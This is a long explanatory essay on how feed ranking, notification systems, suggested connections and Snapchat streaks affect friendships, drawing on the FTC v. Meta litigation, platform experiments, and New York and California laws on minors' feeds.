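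That seems right for questions about whether a company cares about its users. The satisfaction question deserves more weight, and none of these objections applies to a survey that asks specifically about friends' posts. The comparison between countries is also less controlled than it looks, because friends and what they post differ between countries even if the software is the same.

Another reason the court discounted sentiment was that a Meta study had found it had no consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or liked, or on advertising revenue. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to forecast usage. But the reason to ask people what they value is that their behaviour may not show it, so a mismatch with their behaviour is not enough reason to reject their answers.

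One piece of behavioural evidence counts against the idea that people badly miss their friends' posts. John List, an economist testifying for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. He then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of their time beforehand. A ratio above 1 meant people favoured that app as a replacement.

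| App | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app had a ratio much above 1, except the phone's browser, at 1.6 for people who cut Instagram. Writing to a friend takes less time than watching videos, so people who had mainly used Facebook to keep up with friends could have switched to messaging apps without adding many minutes there. How people spend their spare time is a fair test of which apps compete for it, but not of whether they still know what is happening in each other's lives.

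### Whether ranking discouraged posting

An internal Instagram presentation concluded that ranking was "unlikely" to explain the shrinking share of friends' content and attributed the decline to a shortage of posts. The court agreed that the share fell mostly because friends "simply post less". Ranking could still have contributed indirectly, because people may post less when fewer friends see and answer their posts.

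Suppose a new ranking shows each friend's post to 30% fewer people, and the posters get fewer replies, so they post 10% less. Friends' posts then receive 37% fewer views in total. An analyst who counted the posts would find 10% fewer, and might blame the users for a decline that the ranking started.

There is some evidence for each step of the loop. Tu and colleagues reported that LinkedIn got more people to keep posting by directing more feedback to them. The redacted Facebook test increased original sharing, so social norms outside the company's control were not the only influence on how much people posted. The court's list of causes is also consistent with such a loop, because the court attributed the new norm against public posting partly to the other five changes, including recommendation algorithms and TikTok-style video.

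The timing suggests that ranked video did not start the decline in friends' posts. Original posts on Facebook had been falling for years before the company rebuilt its feed in 2018. By then, two years before Reels, users already shared pictures overwhelmingly by direct message. Messaging probably began the decline, which would have continued to some extent under any feed. Replacing friends' posts with strangers' videos may have sped it up, but the trial evidence doesn't show by how much.

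The 20% test could hardly have measured this, because it changed readers' feeds rather than posters' audiences. If 1% of users had received the extra friends' posts, only one or two of Ben's 150 friends would have been among them. His audience would have grown by about 0.2%, too little for him to notice, let alone post more. If everyone's feed had changed, his audience would have grown by about 20%, and the effect on his posting might have been quite different.

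### The appeal

The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Its main argument, Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, is that the judge should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the FTC sued in 2020, not when the case came to trial. Friends' posts made up more of both feeds in the earlier period. Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the agency in the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* and other states.

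*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) argues that the court committed the "Cellophane fallacy" when interpreting users' behaviour. The fallacy is named after a 1956 case about the packaging material. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so it can have a monopoly even if some customers would switch at the current price. For a free app, the equivalent of a higher price is lower quality. The brief also argues that the test without ads is consistent with monopoly power, because Meta gains little by treating its users better if removing every ad increases use by only 7%. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) likewise criticized the weight the court gave to experiments on where people's time went. The court had considered the fallacy and thought it a minor risk here, partly because ads affected use so little.

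A similar problem could affect the 20% test even if Meta has never been a monopoly. By 2021, the people who cared most about their friends' news may already have moved to group chats. The remaining users would then respond little to a few more friends' posts, and their response would be weak evidence of what the others had wanted from the feed.

Meta's August reply relies on the low shares of friends' posts, under 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta on 27 August, before the appeals court had scheduled oral argument. On 6 October the FTC was still asking the court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). A reversal could change which year's market matters or which apps belong in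 it without deciding whether people would be better off seeing more of their friends' posts.

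## Experiments on feed order and suggested connections

Meta was adjusting a ranked feed when it tested showing 20% more or fewer friends' posts. In 2020, academics and Meta staff replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, newest posts first, for some Facebook and Instagram users, while others kept the usual algorithm. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups over three months around the US election.

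### Posts in order of time

The participants were US adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds, and the researchers randomly assigned which feed each person got. Those with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of that time on competing platforms instead. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that over the whole study, time on TikTok rose by 36% (2.19 hours) and time on YouTube by 20% (5.63 hours).

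On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Participants' political attitudes and knowledge didn't detectably change. The researchers were studying an election, so we can learn little about friendship from these results.

It's natural to assume that switching off the algorithm would bring friends back into the feed, but it could do the reverse. Without ranking, friends' share of the feed is simply their share of the posts:

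$$\text{friends' share} = \frac{F}{F+G+P}$$

*F*, *G* and *P* are the numbers of posts from friends, groups and pages. Suppose Ana's friends write 8 posts in a day, her groups produce 120 and the pages she follows produce 72. Friends then supply 4% of her chronological feed, so if she reads 50 posts, about two come from friends. A ranked feed in which friends supply 15% would show her seven or eight, nearly everything they wrote. If she left her groups and unfollowed most of the pages, she would see all eight in the chronological feed.

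Groups and pages supplied about 30–35% of what Facebook feeds showed in 2021 and 2022, according to Meta figures in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). A critic quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023) argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had joined huge groups that would flood a time-ordered feed.

Groups took up space in the same way in a sister experiment, in which the researchers removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds, whether it came from a friend, a group or a page. Friends' share of what these people saw fell by 10 percentage points, Iyer reports, while groups gained 8 points and pages 2. This fits the trial evidence that friends write too few original posts to fill a feed. The share that friends lost presumably consisted of articles and videos they had passed on, so people may not have seen fewer of their original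 posts.

When Ana logs in also matters more without ranking. If Ben posts at eight in the morning and she opens the app at nine at night, over a hundred of the day's 200 posts are above his. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Position didn't change how they judged the posts' quality or relevance. If Ana passes over Ben's news because it is far down, a model that doesn't correct for position will underestimate her interest in him.

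### What three months can show

Like Meta's 20% test, the experiment changed readers' feeds but barely altered any poster's audience, so it can't show how people would post if everyone had a chronological feed. Iyer notes that people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

Three months is also a short time for a friendship. In Roberts and Dunbar's group of students, 51.4% of the friends in the inner layer had dropped out of it after 18 months. At a constant rate, that is about 11.3% every three months. If a new feed made friendships fade a tenth faster, the loss after three months would be 12.4% instead of 11.3%, a difference of about one friendship in a hundred. After 18 months, the difference would be 3.4 in a hundred.

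Researchers would need roughly 15,000 close friendships in each group to detect the three-month difference reliably. Meta could recruit enough people for that, but someone would have to ask them about their friends at the start and the end.

### Preferences and behaviour

In a September 2026 YouGov poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans said they preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred the chronological feed and 44% the algorithmic one.

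The poll doesn't show that heavy use makes people like the algorithm, because people who already like it presumably use social media more. But a company that judges feeds by total minutes gives the most weight to the people who like the algorithm best. The Meta experiments also relied on heavy users. In the test without reshares, even the comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user.

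Behaviour on X seems to contradict the poll. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological tab and an algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that only 24% of participants were using the chronological tab. But the algorithmic tab was the default, and many people never change a default. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than the others, the opposite of what the poll would suggest.

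Gauthier and colleagues then paid people to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off lowered the index by about 0.06, which could have been due to chance. Neither change had a significant effect on well-being.

The study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size on well-being. Its reported figures imply margins of error of about 0.07 standard deviations for switching the algorithm on and 0.04 for switching it off, and Cunningham and colleagues put the usual effect of a ranking change on general well-being at under 0.05.

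The study also recorded how popular the posts in each feed were, which bears more directly on friends.

| Likes on a post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of posts had no more than | 4 | 174 |
| Half had no more than | 40 | 933 |
| Three-quarters had no more than | 342 | 8,197 |

News from an ordinary person to a few dozen friends would not stand out in the first feed but would be unusual in the second. Few people have friends who regularly get 933 likes, but the table can't show how many friends' posts disappeared, because Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts by politics and type, not by whether the user knew their owners.

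People new to the algorithm also began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Something similar could happen with groups and pages. If Facebook's suggestions led Ana to join her noisy groups, she would still belong to all of them after turning off the ranking.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a simulation, based on political accounts, in which a chronological feed lowered engagement on average but spread it more evenly across the accounts a user already followed. This suggests that quieter accounts would benefit. But the simulation counted an account as followed only if the user had reposted it in the previous month. A dormant tie such as Ben would never qualify, so the result doesn't show whether a chronological feed would help Ana hear from him.

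Ranked feeds have also changed since 2020, when the comparison was mostly between two ways of ordering posts from accounts people had chosen. In February 2026, 1,000 people in the UK classified the top four posts in their most used feed for the think tank IPPR. IPPR's *Revealed* found twice as many posts from strangers as from friends and family. A chronological feed limited to followed accounts would remove the strangers' posts, so switching to one might now raise friends' share of the feed, especially for people who follow few pages and groups, even if it would have lowered that share in 2020.

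### Muting strangers

Users can also change whom they see in their own feeds. In *Follow Friends, One Hour a Day*, Xu, Fogelson and Rubens (2021) divided University of Pennsylvania undergraduates into three groups for four weeks. One group used social media as usual, another limited it to 60 minutes a day, and the third kept to the same limit, muted strangers on Instagram and stopped using TikTok.

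The poster gives test statistics but no average improvement in points. The statistics do allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in an outcome the three groups account for, once the analysis has allowed for anything else in the model:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{2F}{2F + d}$$

*F* is the test statistic and *d* is a number that grows with the sample. A value of 5% would mean that 95% of the remaining differences between students were unrelated to their group.

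| Outcome | Who showed the effect | *F* | *d* | *p* | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Most distressed students | 4.54 | 132 | 0.013 | 6% |
| Fear of missing out | Most distressed students | 3.47 | 45 | 0.040 | 13% |
| Comparing oneself with others | All students | 3.69 | 132 | 0.028 | 5% |

Judging from the values of *d*, there were about 135 students in the larger analyses and about 48 in the smaller one. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in depression to the time limit and the other two falls to muting. The falls are large enough to be useful if they are real. But the students answered several questionnaires, and two of the three results concern only the most distressed, so a *p* of 0.04 is weak evidence. A reader commenting on the project's page for *Follow Friends, One Hour a Day* asked how the researchers had picked out the most distressed and how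 many there were. The journal version, *Follow Friends One Hour a Day* (2023), makes a broader claim in its subtitle, that limiting time and muting strangers "improves well-being".

The comparison also can't separate the effect of muting from the effect of giving up TikTok, because the same students did both. The reader raised another possibility, that the act of muting might itself have helped. Going through a list of accounts and deciding who matters may make people feel more in control, and they wouldn't get that feeling if a platform quietly removed the same accounts.

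The treatment was hard to carry out on Instagram. Xu and colleagues report that muting was glitchy and that the app kept showing Reels and other posts from strangers. Ana can mute an account she follows, but that does little to stop recommended posts from accounts she has never heard of.

A larger trial in Canada did measure loneliness. Mikami, Khalis and Karasavva randomly assigned 393 people aged 17 to 29, all with some symptoms of poor mental health, to a tutorial on using social media, to abstinence from it, or to a comparison group. The tutorial encouraged people to mute or unfollow accounts that provoked envy and to put close friendships first, according to UBC News' *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* (2024). Simply Psychology's *Logging Out Or Leaning In?* reports that after six weeks, only the tutorial group had become less lonely and less afraid of missing out relative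 to the comparison group. Abstinence reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety but not loneliness.

This is better evidence than the Penn study that people benefit from steering their use toward friends. But the tutorial changed several habits at once, so we can't attribute the gain to seeing different posts. People who set out to put close friends first may simply write to them more. The participants also knew what the tutorial was meant to achieve when they rated their loneliness. Neither trial measured whether the friends felt any closer.

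### LinkedIn's suggested connections

Platforms influence whom people meet as well as whom they hear from. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature ranks suggested contacts by combining predictions of whether the member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept, and how much the two will engage with each other afterwards. LinkedIn adjusted these components in experiments in 2015 and 2019, randomly assigning more than 20 million members to different versions. Some versions suggested more people with many mutual connections, and others suggested more people with few.

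The 2015 experiment covered over 4 million people, who made 19 million new connections. The 2019 experiments covered over 16 million, who made about 2 billion connections, sent more than 70 million job applications and found 600,000 new jobs. In 2022, researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT published an analysis of which new connections had helped people change jobs.

They measured the strength of a tie partly by the overlap between two people's contacts before they connected:

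$$\text{strength}_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{D_i + D_j - M_{ij} - 2}$$

*M* is the number of mutual connections and each *D* is one person's total number of connections. If Ana has 200 connections, a woman she met at a conference has 152, and they share 10, the strength is 10/340, or about 0.03. The researchers also counted the messages two people exchanged after connecting.

Ordinary data can mislead because two accountants with forty mutual contacts may end up at the same firm after training together, even if neither helped the other. The researchers therefore used only the differences in ties that random assignment had caused. To use invented numbers, suppose one version leads members to add 0.2 more weak ties each than another does, and 2 more members in every 10,000 find a job. Each extra weak tie then accounts for 0.0002/0.2 = 0.001 jobs, or one job per thousand ties. Some versions increased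 the total number of ties and others mainly changed the mix of strong and weak ties, which let the researchers separate the strength of ties from their number.

| Measure of tie strength | Ordinary correlation | Experimental estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual connections | Stronger ties go with more job moves | The chance of a job move rises up to about 10 mutual connections, then falls |
| Messages exchanged | Stronger ties go with more job moves | The weakest ties help most and the strongest help least |

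The strongest ties do badly because, as Granovetter argued, close contacts tend to know about the same openings. A few mutual connections probably help because someone with none may work in an unrelated field or have no reason to answer a stranger's question. The researchers didn't test that explanation directly, but they found that people who gained weak ties applied for more jobs. The advantage of weak ties was clearest in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties led to more applications in less digital industries.

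The estimates are for each added tie, so they also answer Donald Light's objection that weak ties might carry most job news only because people have so many of them.

The researchers couldn't observe anyone passing on a job lead, so they counted a job as coming through a tie if, at least a year before one person joined a company, the other already worked there and the two were already connected. Some of these people would have joined anyway, though random assignment should keep that from favouring one kind of tie. The findings based on message counts are less secure than those based on mutual connections, because members sent the messages after the tie existed, and the experiment didn't assign how much two people wrote to each other.

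If the message result holds, ranking suggestions by engagement has a flaw. A formula that gives more weight to predicted engagement will favour pairs who are likely to write to each other often, and those ties were the least likely to produce a job. The woman from the conference might send Ana only two messages in three years, one of them about an opening, and a ranking by message count would put her near the bottom.

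The opposite advice might well be better for friendship. A person can get a job through someone she never speaks to again, and the LinkedIn analysis didn't measure whether any of the new contacts became friends or whether members lost touch with old ones. A platform that optimized for job moves would suggest that Ana connect with acquaintances of acquaintances rather than people who would help her if she fell ill.

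### Bias toward one's own group

Suggested friends may also be ranked more fairly than friends' posts. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people are more prejudiced when they act quickly. People scroll quickly and choose friends more slowly, so an algorithm that learns from scrolling should favour people of the user's own group more than an algorithm that learns from friend requests would.

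To test this, they had 662 US Facebook users share their screens, go through the first 60 items in their feeds, and rate each post from a person on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Interviewers recorded the post's position and the poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by people of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. Relatives didn't account for the difference. The researchers also examined the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of the users and detected no bias. The margin of error ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

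The difference of 1.19 places in 60 is small, but the feed also responded weakly to users' wishes. In the least wanted quarter, posts from friends of the user's own race ranked about as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up, so a friend's race mattered about as much as a substantial difference in how much the user wanted to see the post. All of these posts had already reached the first 60, so the comparison doesn't show how well the feed chose them from everything available.

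Users' own ratings showed no clear preference for their own group. In a subsample of 104 people, the share of posts from the user's own group grew at each step from wish to action:

| Posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| The ten the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| The last ten the user reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Agan and colleagues asked 50 participants to guess the study's purpose, and none mentioned race. This makes it less likely that participants hid their prejudices when rating posts.

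It is less certain that speed explains the bias than that the bias exists. Facebook's two algorithms differ in many ways, and users rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, not by how much they wanted to befriend them. A laboratory experiment isolated speed by asking 981 people to choose films that strangers had recommended. They were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender's name suggested their own group when they were under time pressure, and 1.4 points more likely when they had plenty of time. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant preference in either condition. Yet in both experiments, an algorithm trained on the hurried choices favoured the user's own group more than one trained on the unhurried choices.

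An audit of 200 Facebook users in India found much the same pattern by religion as the American audit had found by race. Posts from people of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher than equally wanted posts from others. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable bias, though the smaller sample could have hidden a moderate one. Many of the lower-ranked posts came from people the user had already chosen as friends. If a Hindu user and a Muslim user become friends on Facebook but then see less of each other's news, their friend counts still include the tie, even though the feed does less to maintain it.

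## Experiments on notifications

A feed can only reorder posts for people who have already opened the app. A notification can prompt someone to open it, so platforms judge notifications largely by whether the recipient does.

### How LinkedIn decides what to send

*A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) sets out a rule of this kind for LinkedIn. For each available notification, the system predicts the chance of a click, *P*, and how much sending it would increase the member's engagement, *ΔF*. It then looks for the set of notifications with the largest total gain in engagement, subject to a minimum number of clicks and a maximum number of sends. If each click earns a credit κ₁ and each send costs κ₂, the quantity to maximize is

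$$\sum_i y_i\,(\Delta F_i + \kappa_1 P_i - \kappa_2)$$

where *y* is 1 if the system sends the notification and 0 if it doesn't. Each notification has its own term in the sum, so the system should send it whenever

$$\Delta F_i + \kappa_1 P_i > \kappa_2$$

The threshold κ₂ is the same for every member, and it rises when the company allows fewer notifications in total.

Suppose *ΔF* is the increase in Ana's chance of opening the app this evening, κ₁ is 0.5 and κ₂ is 0.2. All the numbers here are invented.

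| Alert | Chance of a visit without it | With it | Chance of a tap | Score | Sent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has written to her | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| A stranger has posted an axe video | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Ben has written, on an evening when she will probably visit anyway | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.18 | No |

The first two alerts get the same score, although one may lead to dinner with Ben and the other to 15 minutes of watching axe restoration. The third fails because Ana would probably visit without it. Holding it back makes sense if the aim is extra visits, but she might have liked to hear from Ben before nine o'clock. Instagram avoids this mistake by leaving messages out of its ranking, but an alert about Ben's new post would have the same problem.

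Instagram has also judged notifications by the extra visits they produce. Meta (2022) described a model that selects the users and notifications for which sending makes the most difference, instead of those with the highest predicted click rate. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and engagement did not fall, so many of the earlier notifications had evidently added little engagement.

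A rule that scores one alert at a time ignores how alerts add up. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system LinkedIn built to deal with this. Members may visit hours or days after an alert, and often because of several alerts together. The system therefore learns a policy for the whole sequence. At each decision it looks at the member's situation, including how many notifications she has had since her last visit, and chooses to send or not. It then collects a reward, which in simplified form is

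$$r = w_1 \times \text{clicks} + w_2 \times \text{visits} - w_3 \times \text{notifications sent}$$

The system is trained to maximize total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. It learns from records of past decisions because a half-trained system making live decisions could pester members and lose their trust. In a live test, it performed better than an approach that predicted how members would respond to each notification.

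The reward counts every visit between one decision and the next, whatever the member does when she arrives. Similarly, to estimate whether Ana wants a Facebook notification, Meta uses the number of alerts of the same type that she has clicked, such as birthday reminders or news of friends' activities. This number doesn't distinguish alerts about Ben from alerts of the same type about a former colleague.

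### Opting out and daily limits

Annoyance affects these systems mainly when it leads people to turn notifications off. Suppose one more alert would bring 0.15 extra visits but has a 0.1% chance of making Ana turn off notifications that would have brought 200 visits over the next year. The expected loss is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 visits, so a system that counted this loss wouldn't send the alert. If the settings were so hard to find that the chance dropped to 0.02%, the expected loss would be only 0.04 visits, and the system would send the alert even though it would annoy Ana just as much.

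A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people welcome the notifications they receive, because some settings take work to change. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers using privacy and safety settings, found that Instagram and Snapchat spread their notification controls over separate screens for posts, messages, activity and other alerts. Many categories were on by default. One participant gave up near the top of the menus and said, "I just leave it like that." Another worked through TikTok's settings, most of which were in one place, and chose which alerts to keep.

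Platforms also limit how many notifications they send. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019) explains that LinkedIn introduced a daily cap to avoid overwhelming members, then replaced it with personal caps, which improved several measures of engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) notes that a policy that was optimal for the true business objective wouldn't need a separate limit. Someone following a breaking news event may want many alerts that day and none the next. The caps suggest that the scores miss some of the harm of interrupting people.

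A limit can also work as a target. In *TIM* (2024), a system for timing notifications, each user has a daily quota *q*, and the system spreads it over *K* periods of the day to maximize clicks. A penalty λ discourages bunching. If *p* is the predicted click rate in a period and *p̄* is the average over the day, the solution is

$$n_k = \frac{q}{K} + \frac{p_k - \bar p}{2\lambda}$$

as long as no *n* is negative. Say Ana's quota is six, λ is 0.02, and her click rates are 5% in the morning, 8% in the afternoon and 14% late at night. She then gets an average of 1 alert in the morning, 1.75 in the afternoon and 3.25 late at night. The system sends most when she is most likely to tap, which may be when she is lying awake and would be better off asleep.

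Engineers are still working on when to send notifications. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) notes that plans made in advance become outdated, while checking every few minutes wastes computing power, and proposes a system that also decides when to reconsider. This could get news of Ben to Ana sooner, if the system selected that news to send.

### A year of fewer notifications

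Facebook tested sending people only a few notifications. According to its data scientists' account, reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), people were more satisfied but at first used the app less. The team suspected that satisfied users would eventually come back on their own, so it kept the test running for a year. Use gradually rose again, and by the end people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

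Some invented numbers show how a short test could get the sign wrong. Suppose Ana opens the app ten times a day, four of them because of notifications. Facebook cuts those four visits to one. Her other visits slowly rise from six towards ten as she stops finding the app a nuisance:

$$\text{other visits} = 6 + 4\,(1 - e^{-t/6})$$

with *t* in months.

| Time since the change | Visits from notifications | Other visits | Total |
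|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Two weeks | 1 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Three months | 1 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| One year | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most companies would stop after two weeks, when a test would show a loss of 27%. Even a test as long as the 2020 chronological-feed experiment would show a loss of 14%. Ana's total doesn't return to ten until the ninth month.

The result is encouraging because it means a company can sometimes interrupt people less without losing them. The theory of long-run retention predicts this when the person who is annoyed is also the one who can leave. But the team presented the rise in use as proof that the change was right. If Ana had called Ben more often and never gone back to ten visits, fewer notifications might have been even better for her, yet the same test would have counted against the change.

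The effect of cutting notifications also depends on which ones Facebook keeps. If it keeps the ones Ana is most likely to click, the first ones it cuts may be news from people she has lost touch with.

### Set delivery times

Phones can also deliver notifications less often without dropping any. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) built an app that held back a phone's notifications and delivered them together at predictable times. They randomly assigned 237 people to get notifications as usual, in batches or not at all, and had them report their experiences in daily diaries.

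People who received their notifications in batches three times a day were more attentive, happier, more productive and less stressed than people who received them as usual. Those who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a summary of the study, attributes the gains in mood and productivity to better attention.

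The third group's anxiety is the finding most relevant to friendship. When her phone is silent, Ana doesn't know whether Ben has written, so she keeps checking or wondering. If notifications arrive in batches, she knows that anything he sent will appear by the afternoon. An engagement model that treats notifications only as interruptions would leave out this reassurance.

Batching also delays messages that need a quick reply. If messages arrive at random and deliveries are eight hours apart, the average wait is four hours. That makes no difference to Ben's news that he is moving home in the spring, but it matters a good deal if he is standing outside Ana's building. The trial held back both messages and promotional alerts, so it didn't test whether people would do even better if friends' messages came at once and everything else waited. The participants also knew how their notifications were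 being delivered, which may have affected what they wrote in their diaries.

Many people go further and turn notifications off, which is common advice for cutting screen time. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) observes that there was little empirical evidence for this advice. Based on the results from Fitz and colleagues, turning notifications off is a poor default for anyone waiting to hear from a friend.

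### Streaks and friend rankings

In all these systems the platform counts behaviour for its own use. Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, shows some of its counts to the friends themselves. One of these is the streak, the number of days in a row that two people have sent each other a photo or video. The number appears beside the friend's name, with an hourglass when the streak is about to lapse.

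Streaks reward frequent contact, which slowed the fading of friendships in Roberts and Dunbar's group of students, though mostly for women. A streak might also help two shy people by prompting them to get in touch every day. But a streak continues whatever the photos show. Teenagers have told researchers and reporters that they send blank pictures to dozens of people each morning, and that they give a friend their password before a holiday so the friend can keep their streaks going. Some also describe a long streak as proof of closeness, and a lost one as a cause of quarrels. These accounts show that streaks can change how friends behave, but not how often streaks help or harm a friendship.

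The end of a streak is poor evidence that a friendship has cooled. Suppose Ana and Carla each forget, independently, one day in a hundred. The chance that both remember on a given day is 0.99², or about 98%, and the chance that a streak lasts 100 days is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

They will therefore break it about seven times out of eight, even if nothing has changed between them. If Carla doesn't know this, she may take Ana's missed day personally. Facebook users interviewed by Eslami and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when a friend's posts stopped appearing. Snap, which owns Snapchat, has let users restore lost streaks, in some cases for a fee. This spares people an accidental loss, but it also lets Snap earn money from their distress at losing a number it created.

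Snapchat's paid version had a "Solar System" feature that showed subscribers where they ranked among a friend's closest contacts on the app, representing the closest contact as the nearest planet. In April 2024, after press reports that teenagers found this upsetting, Snap turned the feature off by default but let subscribers turn it on.

The ranking has two problems that a streak doesn't. Only one person can be first, so Ana can move down Ben's list when he makes a new friend, even if he writes to her as much as ever. They may also rank each other differently. And if Ben is the friend she sees every day at work, they may have little reason to message, and the app would place him among the outer planets. Gilbert and Karahalios's model made the same error about two school friends who kept in touch by phone, but that error stayed in the research data, while Snapchat showed its ranking to one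 of the friends.

### Notification hours and feeds for minors

New York and California have passed laws that restrict night-time notifications and engagement-ranked feeds for minors. Inside Privacy reports that New York released the final rules for its SAFE for Kids Act on July 28, 2026, and that the act takes effect on January 25, 2027. A covered platform will have to establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent, before it shows a feed personalized with information about the user or device. It will need separate consent to send minors notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

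Feeds based on accounts a user follows can fall outside the restriction, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). A 15-year-old could therefore still see her friends' posts, though a busy page she follows could bury them in a chronological feed. NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked a federal court on November 23 to block the rules. It argues that New York is interfering with how platforms arrange speech, and that age checks burden adults who want to keep personalized feeds. The state responds that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms.

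The night-time limit may affect the timing of alerts more than their number. In the earlier example, if the law removed the late-night period and the quota stayed at six, the system would send about 2.6 alerts in the morning and 3.4 in the afternoon. That would probably still help someone who needs sleep. The batching trial supports such a limit only indirectly, because it tested three deliveries a day rather than nights without alerts.

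California's law, SB 976, covers more hours. The California Legislature's summary of the bill lists midnight to 6 a.m. every day, and 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays from September through May. Parents can consent to notifications at those times. From January 1, 2027, the limits would also apply to users whose age the company hasn't reasonably determined. The summary refers to notifications in general, whereas New York's limit concerns alerts about restricted feeds, so California's rule would hold back an alert about a friend's 1 a.m. message, while New York's presumably would not. A teenager might welcome the quiet, but might also miss a message from a friend who felt unable to write to anyone else.

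Courts have blocked some parts of the California law but not others. A federal judge blocked its limits on notification hours on December 31, 2024, according to *NetChoice v. Bonta*, an encyclopedia entry on the litigation. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) reports that the appeals court refused in September 2025 to block the feed restrictions. The same court ruled against a provision that kept minors from seeing how many likes a post had.

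Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenge. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge refused to suspend the feed provisions during the companies' appeal because they had not shown that complying would do them irreparable harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports the challenge on different grounds. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) explains its view that the law infringes the rights of teenagers as well as companies, because teenagers rely on recommendations to find other people's speech and to spread their own.

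California has since passed a stricter law, AB 1709, which is due to take effect in January 2027. It would bar platforms from offering "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, to anyone under 16. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the three companies sued in early November. The EFF argued before the bill passed that it was broad enough to amount to a ban on social media for teenagers. If platforms responded by shutting out everyone under 16, those users would lose access to their friends' posts as well as strangers' videos.

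## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

Some experiments change the order of a feed or cut notifications, while others take people off the platform entirely for a few weeks. Researchers ask people how much money they would need to stay off it, pay some of them to do so, and then ask how they feel. The answers seem to conflict, because Americans ask for about $100 on average to give up Facebook for a month, yet people who give it up report feeling slightly better.

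### What a payment offer measures

Facebook is free, so its price doesn't show how much a user like Ana values it. If researchers asked her, she might name a high figure in the hope of being paid more, or a low one to seem sensible. Economists avoid this problem with a lottery. Ana names the smallest sum she would accept to leave for a month, and the researchers draw an offer at random. If the offer is higher than her figure, she must leave and is paid the full offer. If it is lower, she keeps her account and gets nothing.

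Suppose a month of access is really worth $60 to her.

| Ana's stated minimum | Random offer | Outcome | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $70 | She leaves and gets $70 | $10 |
| $80 | $70 | She stays | $0 |
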